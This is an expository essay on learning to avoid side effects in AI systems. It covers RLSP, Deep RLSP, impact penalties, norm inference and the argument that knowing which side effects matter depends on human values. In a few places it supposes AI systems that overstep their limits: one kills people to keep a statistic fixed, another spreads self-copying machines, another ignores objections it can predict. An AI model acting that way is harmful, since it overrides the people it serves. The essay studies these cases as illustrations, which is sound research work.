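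Oddly, RLSP does better here when it isn't given Alice's starting position. If she might have started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase is again evidence that she wanted to avoid breaking it, and the robot avoids breaking it too. In the original vase room, the same uncertainty weakens the inferred penalty for breaking the vase, because in many of the possible pasts Alice had no chance to break anything. It also removes the spurious inferred preference for carpets.

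The researchers also gave RLSP the wrong value of T. When T was too small, RLSP had too little of the past to learn from, and its estimate of what Alice wanted remained uncertain. When T was too large, it still tended to infer correctly what the robot should not do, since a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring tasks. If Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, for example, she can't want apples very much. At worst, performance fell roughly to the level of a robot following the task reward alone.

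### What the inference assumes

RLSP needs a correct model of how the world works. Dust settles on a vase whatever Alice wants, but a robot that didn't know this might conclude from a dusty vase that she likes dust. RLSP also needs suitable features, which the researchers wrote by hand. If no feature recorded whether the vase was broken, no set of weights could penalize breaking it.

The third assumption is that people had a chance to affect whatever is now at stake. People need the oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that anybody wants it there. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, think this limitation hardly matters for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

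RLSP also treats s₀ as the end of whatever Alice was doing. Shah and colleagues warn that the robot may infer bad rewards if it arrives partway through a longer plan. For example, if it starts work while the house is being painted, it may infer that Alice wants her furniture covered with dust sheets.

### Learned preferences and fixed penalties

Shah and his co-authors prefer learning to a fixed impact penalty mainly because people want many irreversible changes. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot asked for coffee. If it is penalised for its impact, it might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker. They also suggest that impact penalties often work because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes make things worse and doing nothing is usually a good option. If that is why the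 penalties work, a robot might do better by inferring what people have arranged, since it could then allow the changes people want.

The easy battery world is a better test than the hard one of whether impact penalties block useful changes. In the hard version, the task reward gives no points for keeping the train running, so even a robot with no impact penalty fails. RLSP supplies the missing reason to act. In the easy version, the task reward does cover the train, and both penalties still discourage the robot from using a battery unless their weight is small.

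Choosing a small weight for an impact measure works only in some cases. In the earlier example of the vase and the omelette, any weight between 0.02 and one third gave the right result for both. But if the detour had reduced the reward by 0.4 instead of 0.02, no single weight would have protected the vase and still allowed the omelette. A learned reward can have one weight for vases and another for eggs, provided that the past contains evidence about both.

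Fixed penalties have an advantage when that evidence is missing. Both protected the vase that Alice never went near, without using any information about her. Relative reachability also needs no hand-written features, although it needs a model of how the world works. A designer who expects gaps in the evidence about people's preferences therefore has some reason to keep a fixed penalty as well.

### Larger environments

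RLSP calculates its sum over pasts exactly, which is practical only in worlds with few states. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which samples likely pasts instead. Starting from s₀, one neural network predicts the action that led there, and another predicts the state before that action. Repeating these two predictions produces a possible past.

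Deep RLSP then simulates forwards from the beginning of that past, using a policy trained on the current guess about the person's reward. It compares the features along the two paths and changes the weights by an amount proportional to

(features on the backward path) − (features on the forward path)

Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. On the backward path the vase is intact, because the path has to end in s₀. On the forward path, the simulated Alice breaks it. The difference lowers the reward for broken vases, and the weights stop changing once the two kinds of path match.

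Another network learns the features from data on random movements, encoding each state as a list of 30 numbers. The reward is still a weighted sum of these features. A network free to build any reward from a single state might reward only s₀.

In the original gridworlds, with hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP. It learned nothing about the distant vase, which Lindner and colleagues consider correct because the vase's survival provides so little evidence. Their judgement about the inference is reasonable, but the robot still has no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

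The larger tests used simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Deep RLSP received one or more snapshots of a body performing a skill and had to recover the skill. The snapshots included joint speeds, which made this easier. From one snapshot of a "cheetah" running forwards, Deep RLSP learned to run with an average score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the policy that had produced the snapshot. A much simpler method that rewards states for resembling the snapshot scored 6,466. For running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730, so simulating the past had little apparent benefit on these tasks. Simulation was more useful when the cheetah was balancing on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of this from one snapshot and the simpler method learned nothing similar, though the researchers had to judge this by watching videos.

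None of the MuJoCo tests involved side effects. Lindner and colleagues say that Deep RLSP could also learn to avoid them, but the evidence in their paper comes only from the gridworlds. An intact vase is good evidence that people care about it when it has survived many occasions on which someone could have broken it, and Deep RLSP may not look back far enough to cover them. Errors build up as the simulation runs backwards, so the researchers stopped after 10 steps and found worse results when they tried up to 30.

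The learned rewards were also fragile. The reward inferred from the balancing cheetah was good enough for light training, but when the researchers trained new policies on it more thoroughly, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

Both versions also assume that one person produced the state the robot finds. In a shared house, one resident may have left the vase alone only because another would have objected.

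## Is learning to avoid side effects really narrow value learning?

Suppose Alice walks around a vase only because her housemate would be upset if it broke. A robot that learns from her to avoid the vase behaves well, but it is unclear whether it has learned Alice's preference, her housemate's, or a house rule. Christiano described narrow value learning in terms of what one person is trying to do, so his account doesn't settle the matter. Splitting the definitions into separate tests makes it easier to see which kinds of side-effect learning count as narrow.

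### Four tests

By Christiano's definition, what the system learns should be instrumental and should be something the person it serves wants. Shah's definition adds that the system only has to behave well in a limited domain. The remaining test is whether people keep giving feedback. In the comments on one of his essays, Shah explained that a system acting by itself for centuries with only narrow value learning would need people to keep it on track, because their instrumental preferences would change in that time.

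| How the robot learns | Instrumental? | Limited domain? | User's own? | Does feedback continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from the user's feedback | Often, but the robot can't tell | Yes | Yes | Not after training |
| Penalty from a simulator | Often, but the robot can't tell | Yes | No, the designer's estimate | Not after training |
| Asking permission | Often, but the robot can't tell | Yes | Yes | No, the robot asks once |
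| Inference from the state of a room | Often, but the robot can't tell | Yes | Assumed | No, the robot sees one state |

All four methods pass the domain test, but mainly because the designers chose small worlds and short lists of features.

The first column is less clear. An owner may object to mud on a rug because guests are coming on Saturday, or because she loves the rug. The robot learns the same penalty in both cases, and the penalty stays the same on Sunday, after the guests have gone. In the first case, the robot treats a means as an end. Usually this only makes the robot too careful, but it can do harm. In the battery world, RLSP wrongly inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around. A robot that followed that reward and could throw things away would have some reason to throw out the last spare, which Alice needs for the train.

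Christiano's distinction between instrumental and terminal preferences depends on why a person wants something, and none of these methods records the reason. The preferences they learn are mostly instrumental, but the methods don't identify them as such.

When a robot infers preferences from a whole environment, it is also less certain that those preferences are the user's own. RLSP assumes a single person, but Shah's newsletter summary of it describes the world as already optimised for "our preferences", meaning those of people in general. This extends the idea naturally beyond one room, but a street or an office reflects compromises among many people, some of whom had more say than others. A robot that inferred a single reward from such a place would not be learning what any particular user wants.

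### Feedback and scope

A commenter on Shah's essay about feedback noticed that Shah and Christiano seemed to be making different distinctions. Christiano's is about how much of a person's values the system learns, and Shah's appeared to be about how much feedback it needs. The commenter pointed out that these can vary independently, which gives a two-by-two grid that the comment didn't fill in, though doing so isn't hard.

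| | People keep giving feedback | No further feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Some instrumental preferences | A household robot whose owner goes on correcting it | A robot that infers preferences from one look at a room |
| All of a person's values | A system that keeps revising its estimate of everything the person wants | Ambitious value learning as Shah described it |

Shah's newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* (2019) describes a system like the one in the bottom left. The system holds a probability distribution over possible reward functions and plans with the expectation that people's feedback will change that distribution. With enough feedback, it should converge on the true reward if that reward was among the possibilities it started with. Shah thinks the true reward probably won't be among them in practice. The setup also assumes that the person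 knows their own true reward function. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a leading proponent of the approach, acknowledges that it unrealistically treats people's preferences as fixed.

For the top left, the newsletter summarises a method by Daniel Brown, Yuchen Cui and colleagues. Their system identifies situations where its uncertainty about the reward could lead it to behave badly, and requests demonstrations in those situations.

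The side-effect methods in the first table all end up in the top right once they stop collecting information. Shah's remark about centuries suggests that a system cannot stay there indefinitely. But a robot with an outdated rug penalty has still learned something narrow. Continuing feedback therefore affects how long narrow learning remains good enough, but it is a poor test of whether the learning was narrow. Shah said much the same to the commenter, explaining that he had not meant to define narrowness by feedback, only to point out that a long-lived narrow learner needs it.

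### Shah's doubt about norms

In another essay from the same series, Shah proposed that AI systems should learn to follow human norms. He reasoned that people don't need a system that does exactly what they want, as long as it never goes so wrong that they lose the chance to build a better one. Ordinary AI research already makes progress on teaching systems what to do. Catastrophes happen when a system doesn't know what not to do, and Shah thought researchers had done little work on getting systems to learn this from people.

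Norms contain much of what a system would need to learn about which side effects to avoid. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Contracts also depend on norms, because no contract covers every eventuality and both sides rely on a shared understanding of what it leaves out. In Shah's example, we expect a cleaner not to break vases on purpose, even though we never mention vases.

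Shah said that norm following is probably not an instance of narrow value learning, even though it sounds like learning to avoid side effects. He gave two reasons in the same newsletter. Narrow value learning also teaches a system what to do, and it can work with a single person, while norm inference probably gives good results only among groups.

Puzzlingly, Shah's essay also offers RLSP as a narrow technique that might pick up norms. His examples are the unbroken vase and a clean carpet, from which a robot can infer a norm against muddy shoes. So protecting the vase is both an achievement of narrow value learning and an example of something that probably isn't narrow value learning.

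These two statements are compatible because a method designed for narrow learning can discover a particular norm, while the general problem of finding out a society's norms may still need something different. But this doesn't tell us whether side-effect learning is more like narrow learning or norm learning. A commenter on the essay usefully separated three features that the word "norm" combines: norms mostly prohibit things, they constrain behaviour without ranking it, and they belong to groups.

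### Prohibitions and goals

Most norms are negative, but the commenter gave helping an injured person in the street as an example of a positive duty, and thought that most learning techniques could pick up both kinds of norm. Another reader noted that doing nothing can also be a problem. For example, a robot that stands still in a doorway stops people from getting out.

If narrow value learning has to teach a system what to do, then RLSP qualifies, because it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more. A penalty learner would not qualify, because its designers supply the task and it learns only what to avoid. This is odd, since the penalty learner is the more modest of the two. It also fits badly with Christiano's example of booking an appointment without inconveniencing anyone, where the assistant has to learn the prohibition too. It seems better to count learning what not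 to do as one half of narrow value learning, since a system that learns only that half learns less and is not more ambitious as a result.

### Constraints and rankings

A reward function ranks everything a system could do, whereas a norm rules some things out without ranking the rest, so there is no best way to comply with "take your shoes off indoors". The commenter considered this the most important of the three contrasts for AI and thought it was underexplored.

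A constraint also contains less information than a ranking, so a system that needs only the constraint has less to learn. Ten plans can be divided into allowed and forbidden ones in 2¹⁰ (1,024) ways, but they can be ranked from best to worst, without ties, in 10! (3,628,800) ways.

Zhang and colleagues' robot, which treats each feature as either locked or free, is very close to a norm follower in this sense. It learns which plans are allowed and uses the task reward to choose among them. The penalty learners instead rank side effects by severity, and RLSP produces a reward for every state of the room.

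Pure constraints can conflict. One reader of Shah's essay imagined a person trapped in a burning apartment and a robot that may not enter private property without an invitation. A system that knows only which actions are forbidden has no basis for choosing which prohibition to break. The box-pushing robot trained by strict approval had a milder version of this problem when every path caused some damage. Side-effect learning therefore needs at least a partial ranking of side effects, which makes it more like value learning than norm following usually is. The ranking can still be local, because a system doesn't need a theory of what makes life worth living to decide that a scratched wall is better than a broken window.

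### Groups and individuals

Norms often settle questions on which individuals have no preference. The commenter's example is which side of the road to drive on. A driver may not care which side it is, as long as everyone uses the same one. Asking a single driver for their personal preference would not tell a robot which side to use, but the robot could learn the local norm without knowing why anyone wants it.

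Observing several people helps a robot distinguish a rule from a personal preference. Suppose a robot sees someone walk around a lawn when it would be quicker to cross it. To use invented numbers, 95% of people go around if there is a rule against walking on the grass, and 30% go around if there is no rule, because they like to. If the robot initially thought a rule was as likely as not, it should now put the probability of a rule at 76%. If five people with different errands all go around, the probability rises to 99.7%, because the chance of all five doing so without a rule is only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The inference fails if they share some other reason for going around, such as wet grass.

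Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built learning agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes that most of the others obey a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, but it doesn't know what the norms are. A newcomer can learn the norms of an existing population by observing when others comply with them and when they violate them. A group whose members begin with different beliefs about the norms can also converge on a shared set.

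This separates two things that RLSP merges. RLSP has to attribute everything Alice does to her own reward, so if she protects the vase for her housemate's sake, it infers that she likes vases. The mistake makes no difference in that room, but it would matter if Alice moved out and took the robot with her.

Some researchers think the whole approach of learning individual preferences is mistaken. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield criticised asking people which of two answers they prefer and building the results into a model. She also criticised taking those judgements from a written document. She considers this approach an inaccurate picture of human beings and an unsafe foundation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences represent human values adequately, and whether AI systems should be aligned with the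 preferences of one or more people at all. If these critics are right, the choice between narrow and ambitious learning concerns how much to learn about preferences, which may be the wrong thing to learn.

That criticism is more persuasive for an assistant serving a whole office than for a robot in one person's living room. Norms are also an imperfect substitute for what people care about. For example, a robot could perfectly learn a house rule after everyone in the house had stopped seeing the point of it. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the values of a system's members from the norms that govern it, and the two can stop matching as members join, leave or change their minds.

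Shah agreed that the three contrasts are distinct, but he was more hopeful about research that tackled them together, because he thought they interact. He suggested starting from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to join a team without a chance to coordinate beforehand. An AI system introduced into a human workplace is in a similar position.

### People who are not the user

Amodei and colleagues were most concerned about negative externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision. For example, the car in Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments learned not to splash pedestrians, but the feedback it learned from represented its user's views, not the pedestrians'.

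This works if the user is considerate, because keeping pedestrians dry is then one of the user's own preferences. But suppose the user doesn't care, and approves every fast drive through a puddle. The car then learns zero penalty for splashing and soaks pedestrians, even though it has learned its user's preferences correctly by Christiano's definition.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, define negative side effects in a way that leaves the user out. For them, a negative side effect is one that impedes the future wellbeing or agency of other agents. Their acting agent receives its normal reward, multiplied by a constant α₁, until it finishes. At the last step it receives

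α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(V, P, s′)

where r₁ is its own reward, s′ is the state in which it leaves the world, and V is a set of value functions. Each of these gives the total reward that somebody else can expect from then on. P is the acting agent's probability distribution over the set, since it may not know who comes next or what they want. F combines all this into one number, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's futures count.

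The researchers tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. They compared it with a method based on later work by Krakovna and colleagues, in which the first agent plans as if it will do the next task itself. Both methods taught the agent to close the fridge so the remaining ingredients didn't spoil. The methods differed when the next cook was unlike the first. After a meal with peanuts, cleaning the kitchen takes one step and disinfecting it takes two, and a cook with an allergy needs it disinfected. The agent that planned as if it were the next cook had no allergy, so it only cleaned, and the next cook couldn't use the kitchen. The agent that took the other cook into account disinfected the kitchen. In another test, a tall agent that planned as if it were the next cook put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook took longer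 to reach it.

A learner that consults only its user risks the same kind of mistake, because the user may not have an allergy either and may never think to mention allergies.

Caring more did not always produce a better result. In a second world, two agents needed the same key to get into a factory. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key and the second could do nothing. A small positive value was enough to make the first agent return the key, with little or no loss to its own reward. At high values, it began carrying materials to the factory for the second agent, and lost so much reward by doing so that the two agents' average reward fell.

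Choosing F is harder to treat as a technical matter. In one example, six agents enter a room by different doors to play with a doll, and the first agent has to decide where to leave it. If F is the average of everyone's expected reward, the first agent leaves the doll near the majority. If F is the reward of whoever would be worst off, it leaves the doll where the farthest person has the shortest walk. If F counts losses but gives no credit for gains, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others. Even knowing exactly how much everyone wants the doll wouldn't tell the agent which rule to use. Somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and the user's feedback about rugs and vases doesn't settle this.

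Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave their agents the other agents' value functions, and left open how a system could acquire a realistic set. One possibility is to infer them from behaviour. Shah's newsletter summarises a driving experiment by Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues that compared two ways for a robot car to anticipate a human driver. The car could assume that the driver was roughly pursuing some reward and infer it, or it could train a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. Inferring the reward took less data, but direct prediction was more accurate once there was enough data. This is slightly discouraging for learning which side effects to avoid, because a network that predicts that a driver will brake contains no estimate of how much the driver minds braking.

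One reader of Shah's essay remarked that norms are already aggregated, so a system that learns them doesn't have to combine everyone's values itself. It can learn "don't splash people" without learning what each pedestrian values. But norms can miss the needs of a particular person. In the peanut example, an agent that followed the sensible norm "wipe the counter when you've finished" would still have kept the cook with the allergy out of the kitchen.

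### Which methods are narrow

Learning a penalty from a user's feedback and asking a user for permission both fit the description of narrow value learning well, as long as the features describe a limited place and the side effects fall on the user. The robot can't tell means from ends, which is a weakness in what it learns but doesn't make this ambitious value learning.

RLSP fits the definition of narrow value learning when one person has arranged the room, and fits less well as more people share it. Norm inference fits partly, because it can stay within a limited domain and doesn't require anyone's ultimate values, but what it learns may not be the preference of the user or any other individual. Impact measures are outside the category because they don't learn what people mind. The decision about how to weigh different people's losses is also outside it, and somebody has to make that decision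 before a system can learn anything useful about a crowd.

Learning what bystanders mind fits the definition of narrow value learning except that the preferences aren't the user's own. What the system needs to know about bystanders is mostly instrumental and local, such as whether the next cook can reach the salt. That seems a good reason to drop "the user's own" from the definition and call learning narrow because of what it covers, whoever holds the preferences. A pedestrian's wish to stay dry is as ordinary as an owner's wish for a clean rug. The practical difference is that the system can ask the owner, but a car can't ask a pedestrian before it splashes them.

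## Does knowing which side effects matter require knowing what people ultimately value?

A system that learns not to put the salt out of a cook's reach has learned something narrow. Some researchers doubt that learning which side effects to avoid can stay this narrow. Almost everything a system does has countless effects, and they argue that it can't pick out the few worth avoiding unless it already knows a lot about what people care about.

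### Two changes of 5%

The best-known statement of this argument is *Value-laden*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. Suppose someone asks an AI system to cure a patient's cancer without any important side effects. If the cure raises the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably doesn't matter much. If it raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's mood, most people would think that matters a lot. Both are 5% changes in blood chemistry. The system may be able to predict everything that follows from each change, but nothing in those predictions marks moods as important.

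Arbital calls a category value-laden if an agent couldn't reliably draw its boundary without a lot of complicated information about human goals. "Important side effect" and "poison" are both examples. Two people can agree about everything vodka does to the body and still disagree about whether it is a poison.

The argument relies on David Hume's distinction between how things are and how they ought to be. A designer could base a utility function on any set of variables, and could choose to protect thyroid hormone but ignore serotonin. An agent with that function could learn all of biology without finding any reason to change it. Arbital adds that people tend to underestimate the problem because their own values are built in, so "bad side effect" seems like a simple idea to them.

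This argument is convincing for a system that studies only blood. But whether this patient would object to a change of mood is a factual question about the patient, and a system that is good at predicting people could answer it without a list of important variables. The system would still need an instruction to go by the patient's objections rather than, for example, the drug company's, and prediction can't supply that instruction. It would also need to assume that the patient's objections reflect what the patient wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish this. Both additions are short, though, compared with a description of everything a patient might mind.

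A system could also predict people's objections accurately and ignore them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the related worry that systems built with current methods will have motivations too alien to be safe. That problem would remain even if a system knew exactly which side effects people mind, because it concerns what motivates the system to act.

### The bucket of water

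In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) applies the same argument to impact measures, which are supposed to work without knowing what people mind. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Armstrong asks whether this is reversible.

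If people care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone had carefully balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, restoring them would take a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath someone's adored husband took before he died, nothing can restore it.

The robot can't solve the problem by always going around the bucket. Almost any action is a huge and permanent loss under some utility function, so a robot that avoided every such loss would never move. Armstrong points out that kicking the bucket is sometimes allowed and sometimes even required, and that only people's preferences distinguish these cases from those where it is forbidden.

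Several researchers replied in the comments. Alex Turner had devised attainable utility preservation, an impact measure that penalises changes in an agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. He thought Armstrong had misunderstood the purpose of impact measures. In his view, they need to stop an agent from gaining so much power at people's expense that people can no longer get it to do what they want, and this doesn't require working out what would affect people least. In this example, the robot would go round the bucket, and that would do no harm.

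Michael Cohen suggested that Turner's measure might distinguish some of the cases by itself. If a salt mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it sets back every goal it was useful for by roughly the cost of replacing it. The penalty would then be higher for expensive mixtures, though Cohen wasn't sure the measure behaves this way. Even if it does, it would protect the industrial water but probably not the bath water, which is easy to replace for every purpose except the widow's.

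Donald Hobson proposed looking at later physical consequences. If tipping out the water would make a nuclear reactor explode, the robot could tell from the energy involved that this was a large effect, without consulting anyone. Armstrong objected that people's idea of "similar enough" doesn't follow physical measures. Someone who needs a liquid of any kind would accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, while the widow would accept no change at all, even though her loss involves very little energy.

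Victoria Krakovna, who proposed the relative reachability measure, which the argument also applies to, summarized the argument in a way that Armstrong called excellent. A value-agnostic measure, meaning one that uses no information about preferences, may give the same penalty whether or not anybody values the water, as with the loved vase and the unwanted one. But Krakovna didn't think that impact measures had to be value-agnostic. If there is a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer can reduce the weight of the penalty so that the robot runs straight through. The designer can also weight some possible states more than others, perhaps using preferences inferred from the way people have arranged the world. Her only condition was that an impact measure should need less information about preferences than value learning in general.

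Armstrong said they were then in full agreement. He had been arguing that low impact requires some human preferences, but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. The bucket example therefore requires much less knowledge of human values than it first seems to. To leave the bath water alone, the robot has to know that the widow wants it kept, but not what she thinks about death or whether keeping the water is good for her.

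### Asking about more than matters

Arbital's own response to the problem is to use a broader category. "Changes that people mind" has a complicated boundary, but "changes" may have a simple one, and it includes everything people mind along with a lot they don't. The system could keep all changes to a minimum and check the remaining ones with a person. Arbital compares this to a library containing every possible book, which holds less information than a library with only one, because nobody had to choose the book.

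For example, suppose a treatment can change ten quantities in a patient's blood, and the patient minds changes in three of them. There are 120 ways to choose three quantities from ten, so the system needs at least seven yes-or-no answers to learn which three matter. It needs no answers if it is told to check all ten.

The broad category requires less information at the start but leads to more questions later. Suppose each treatment plan changes four of the ten quantities, with every set of four equally likely, and the system asks the patient about every change on its list.

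| Quantities on the list | Average questions per plan | Chance of missing a change the patient minds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the three that matter | 1.2 | 0% |
| Two of the three, because the designer forgot one | 0.8 | 40% |
| All ten | 4 | 0% |

The exact list is the best of these, but a designer can't tell by looking at a list whether it is complete. Checking everything takes 3.2 more questions per plan than using the incomplete list and prevents an average of 0.4 unwanted changes, so it is worth doing if one unwanted change is worse than answering eight questions. That is surely true of a change in someone's mood, though perhaps not of a scuff on a skirting board.

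If the system remembers the answers, it can learn the exact list with at most ten questions. So it can safely start with a broad category and use it to learn a narrower one. But this works only if each quantity matters independently of the others. The patient might tolerate drowsiness or a racing heart but not both. Ten quantities can change in 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations, and if each combination needed its own answer, the system might have to ask about all of them. Real preferences are far more regular than this, but the example shows that an exact category can become very long to describe while "check every change" stays just as short.

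Arbital's *Low impact* describes the broad category's own difficulties. Every event has some effect on every later one. Even twitching a thumb slightly disturbs atoms on the other side of the galaxy. A system that checked every change would never finish, so it needs a threshold. In the cancer example, a 10% threshold would miss the change in serotonin, while a 5% threshold would catch it but also prompt a question about thyroid hormone. Whoever sets the threshold needs at least a rough idea of what people mind.

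People also want some of the effects that a task leads to. If a system cures cancer, patients will notice that they feel better, hospitals will lose income and the population will grow. A system that tried to minimise all its effects might kill people to keep the death rate where it was. A designer could exempt everything that follows from the completed task, but that allows too much. In Arbital's example, someone asks a system to paint all cars pink, and it uses microscopic machines that go on copying themselves after the cars are done. The finished job leads people to notice that their cars are pink, but it also leads to machines spreading across the world. The designer has to rely on values to decide that only the first effect is acceptable.

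Arbital considers whether the system could get round this, without any mention of values, by exempting only the typical consequences of a task. For example, almost every way of painting a car pink leads to people seeing a pink car, and very few lead to machines that spread. But if people ask the system to shut down a nuclear power plant, they want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, not to aim for the typical amount.

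Arbital suggests a more limited use for impact measures in case no value-free rule works. The operators approve a few expected effects in advance, such as more people being alive after a cancer cure. The system then reports every other large effect, starting with the largest. The measure only has to detect large effects, and the people who read the reports decide which ones are bad. Zhang and colleagues' robot does something similar on a small scale when it treats every unknown feature as locked and asks about a few of them.

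This leaves much of the work to the operators. They could probably answer four questions about a treatment, but a plan that changed thousands of things would produce thousands of reports, and people who approve long lists stop reading them. Ranking the reports by the size of the change helps only when size is a good guide to importance, which it isn't for the two changes of 5%.

### Keeping the side-effect score separate

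Two years after the discussion of the bucket, Daniel Filan asked Krakovna on AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research, whether anyone could define side effects without referring to what people want. A butterfly that flaps its wings may change the weather worldwide a year later, and that probably shouldn't count as a side effect. If a system deliberately steered a hurricane into an important city, that should count. But it is hard to say what separates the two cases except that people care about one of them.

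Krakovna thought that an impact measure probably couldn't be both value-agnostic and useful, and said that Shah had made this point before. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she accepted the general conclusion. She also conceded, though she said she was not very certain, that if an impact measure has to include learned preferences anyway, building one is not necessarily easier than solving value learning in general.

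She thought keeping a separate measure would make it easier for people to see what the system has learned. Suppose a robot won't clear a table because it predicts a total reward of −3 for doing so. If the robot has learned a single combined reward, an engineer sees only the −3. If it has separate scores, the engineer might see +1 for the task and −4 for disturbing the table, and would know which to correct. Similarly, RLSP learned a spurious positive weight for carpets, which was visible because carpets had their own weight.

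This makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't reduce how much the system has to learn, and a separate penalty inside a large neural network might be no easier to read than a combined reward. A better reply to Krakovna's concession draws on her description, also on AXRP, of side effects research as a minimalistic kind of value alignment. It may be easier to capture a general rule about what people don't want than to specify exactly what they do want, and an agent that follows the rule can avoid catastrophes even when it does its task imperfectly. Unlike value learning in general, a penalty for side effects doesn't have to capture which of two harmless plans people would prefer.

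### What the resources are for

A commenter on Christiano's essay about narrow and ambitious value learning made a different version of the argument, starting from the desire for resources, an instrumental preference that nearly everyone has. The commenter distinguished two ways for a system to learn this preference. It could learn the value per gram of each resource in the circumstances it has already seen, which would be fairly easy but not much use anywhere new. Or it could learn the general concept of a resource, then work out for itself what counts as one in an unfamiliar place and how to trade one against another. This would be far more useful, but the commenter doubted that it was possible, because comparing two resources in a novel situation seems to require at least a rough idea of what people would ultimately use them for.

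Suppose a household robot has learned from ordinary weeks that a litre of heating oil is worth 2 points and a dry kitchen floor is worth 12. The floor is wet, and drying it with the heater would use 5 litres, so the robot uses 10 points' worth of oil to gain 12. But this week snow has blocked the road, and those 5 litres are all the family has to keep warm until it is cleared. Using them up is now a terrible side effect, but the values the robot learned don't reflect this.

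Shah replied that he meant the general version, and that it seemed reasonable to imagine systems learning narrow values about as well as people do. The commenter was much more sceptical, arguing that people are good at learning each other's everyday preferences because they already have a fairly good idea of each other's terminal values. The commenter suggested that Shah might be imagining a system that understood terminal values equally well and used that knowledge the way a human assistant does. An assistant knows roughly what the boss wants out of life and uses this to interpret instructions, but does not set out to maximise it.

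Shah largely accepted this. He expected a system to have some idea of people's terminal values, for example that they don't want to die, and that they probably prefer happiness to suffering and want conscious experience to continue. But he didn't expect that the system could turn this into a function to maximise directly. He also agreed that most of his hope amounted to using narrow value learning to build corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to let people correct, redirect or stop it, though he felt that this summary of his hope was still slightly wrong.

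For the robot with the heating oil, Shah's rough idea would be enough. If the robot knows that the road is blocked, that the oil heats the house and that people don't want to freeze, it can leave the floor wet. It doesn't need to know how the family would compare a long life with an interesting one. A rough idea is less helpful when purposes compete. If the same oil could warm the family or run a neighbour's medical equipment, "people don't want to die" supports both uses, so the robot would have to ask. Shah's position is much more plausible if close calls like this are rare, or if somebody is available to answer.

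His reply is a partial concession, because the system now has to learn a little about terminal values too. The learning is still narrow because the system uses people's deeper aims only to interpret what they want now.

### Some preferences, all preferences or ideal ones

The argument that a system must know people's ultimate values to know which side effects matter combines three claims that need separate evidence. The weakest is that the system needs some information about people's preferences. A stronger claim is that it needs a complete ranking of outcomes, so that it can compare any two. The strongest is that it needs people's idealised values, meaning what they would want if they had thought everything through.

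| Example | What the system needs to be told | Which claim this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two changes in blood chemistry | The patient minds changes of mood | Some preference information |
| The bucket of bath water | The widow wants this water kept | Some preference information |
| Pink cars | Owners accept being surprised but not machines that spread | Some preference information |
| The last of the heating oil | People don't want to freeze | Some preference information, including a rough idea of terminal values |

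Together, these examples make a good case for the weakest claim. None of them requires a complete ranking. A robot that has to choose between breaking a vase and walking a little further needs only that one comparison.

In a later discussion, Armstrong came closer to defending the stronger claim. He agreed that a highly capable system could make someone a cup of tea without destroying the world. But he thought that to know which trade-offs were acceptable while making the tea, the system would need to know so much about human preferences that very little would be left to learn, and it might as well be fully aligned.

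Another researcher answered by comparing two instructions that Alice might give an assistant. She could ask it to help as much as possible while being very sure to avoid anything she would consider catastrophic, and add that doing nothing is always fine if it is in doubt. This seems manageable for a careful person who watches Alice and asks a lot of questions. Alternatively, she could ask for ambitious value learning that covers every possible situation, however bizarre. That is extremely hard, and a small mistake in the learned utility function could be disastrous.

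The difference is that an assistant allowed to do nothing can leave most trade-offs unresolved, so it needs to recognise only the plans that are clearly acceptable. Armstrong's argument is much stronger when doing nothing is also harmful, or when the task can't avoid large effects, but even then ranking the available options is enough.

The examples give the least support to the claim about idealised values, and the bucket example may count against it. Suppose the widow would be happier, after long reflection, if she let the water go. A system that acted on her idealised values might tip it into the pool. Most people would call that the kind of side effect the robot was supposed to avoid, because the water is hers and she wants it now. Arbital gives a harder case, in which a learned category of "person" might leave out a cryonically frozen brain, but the difficulty there is that the training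 examples never covered such a situation.

The serotonin example is harder to dismiss, because the drug changes the person who judges it. A patient who dreaded becoming calmer might be delighted with the change afterwards, so the answer a system gets depends on when it asks. One way to choose between the two answers is to appeal to idealised values, meaning what the patient would think after fully understanding both states of mind. Another is to ask for consent first, as doctors do. A system could follow that rule without settling which version of the patient is right, although somebody has to choose the rule.

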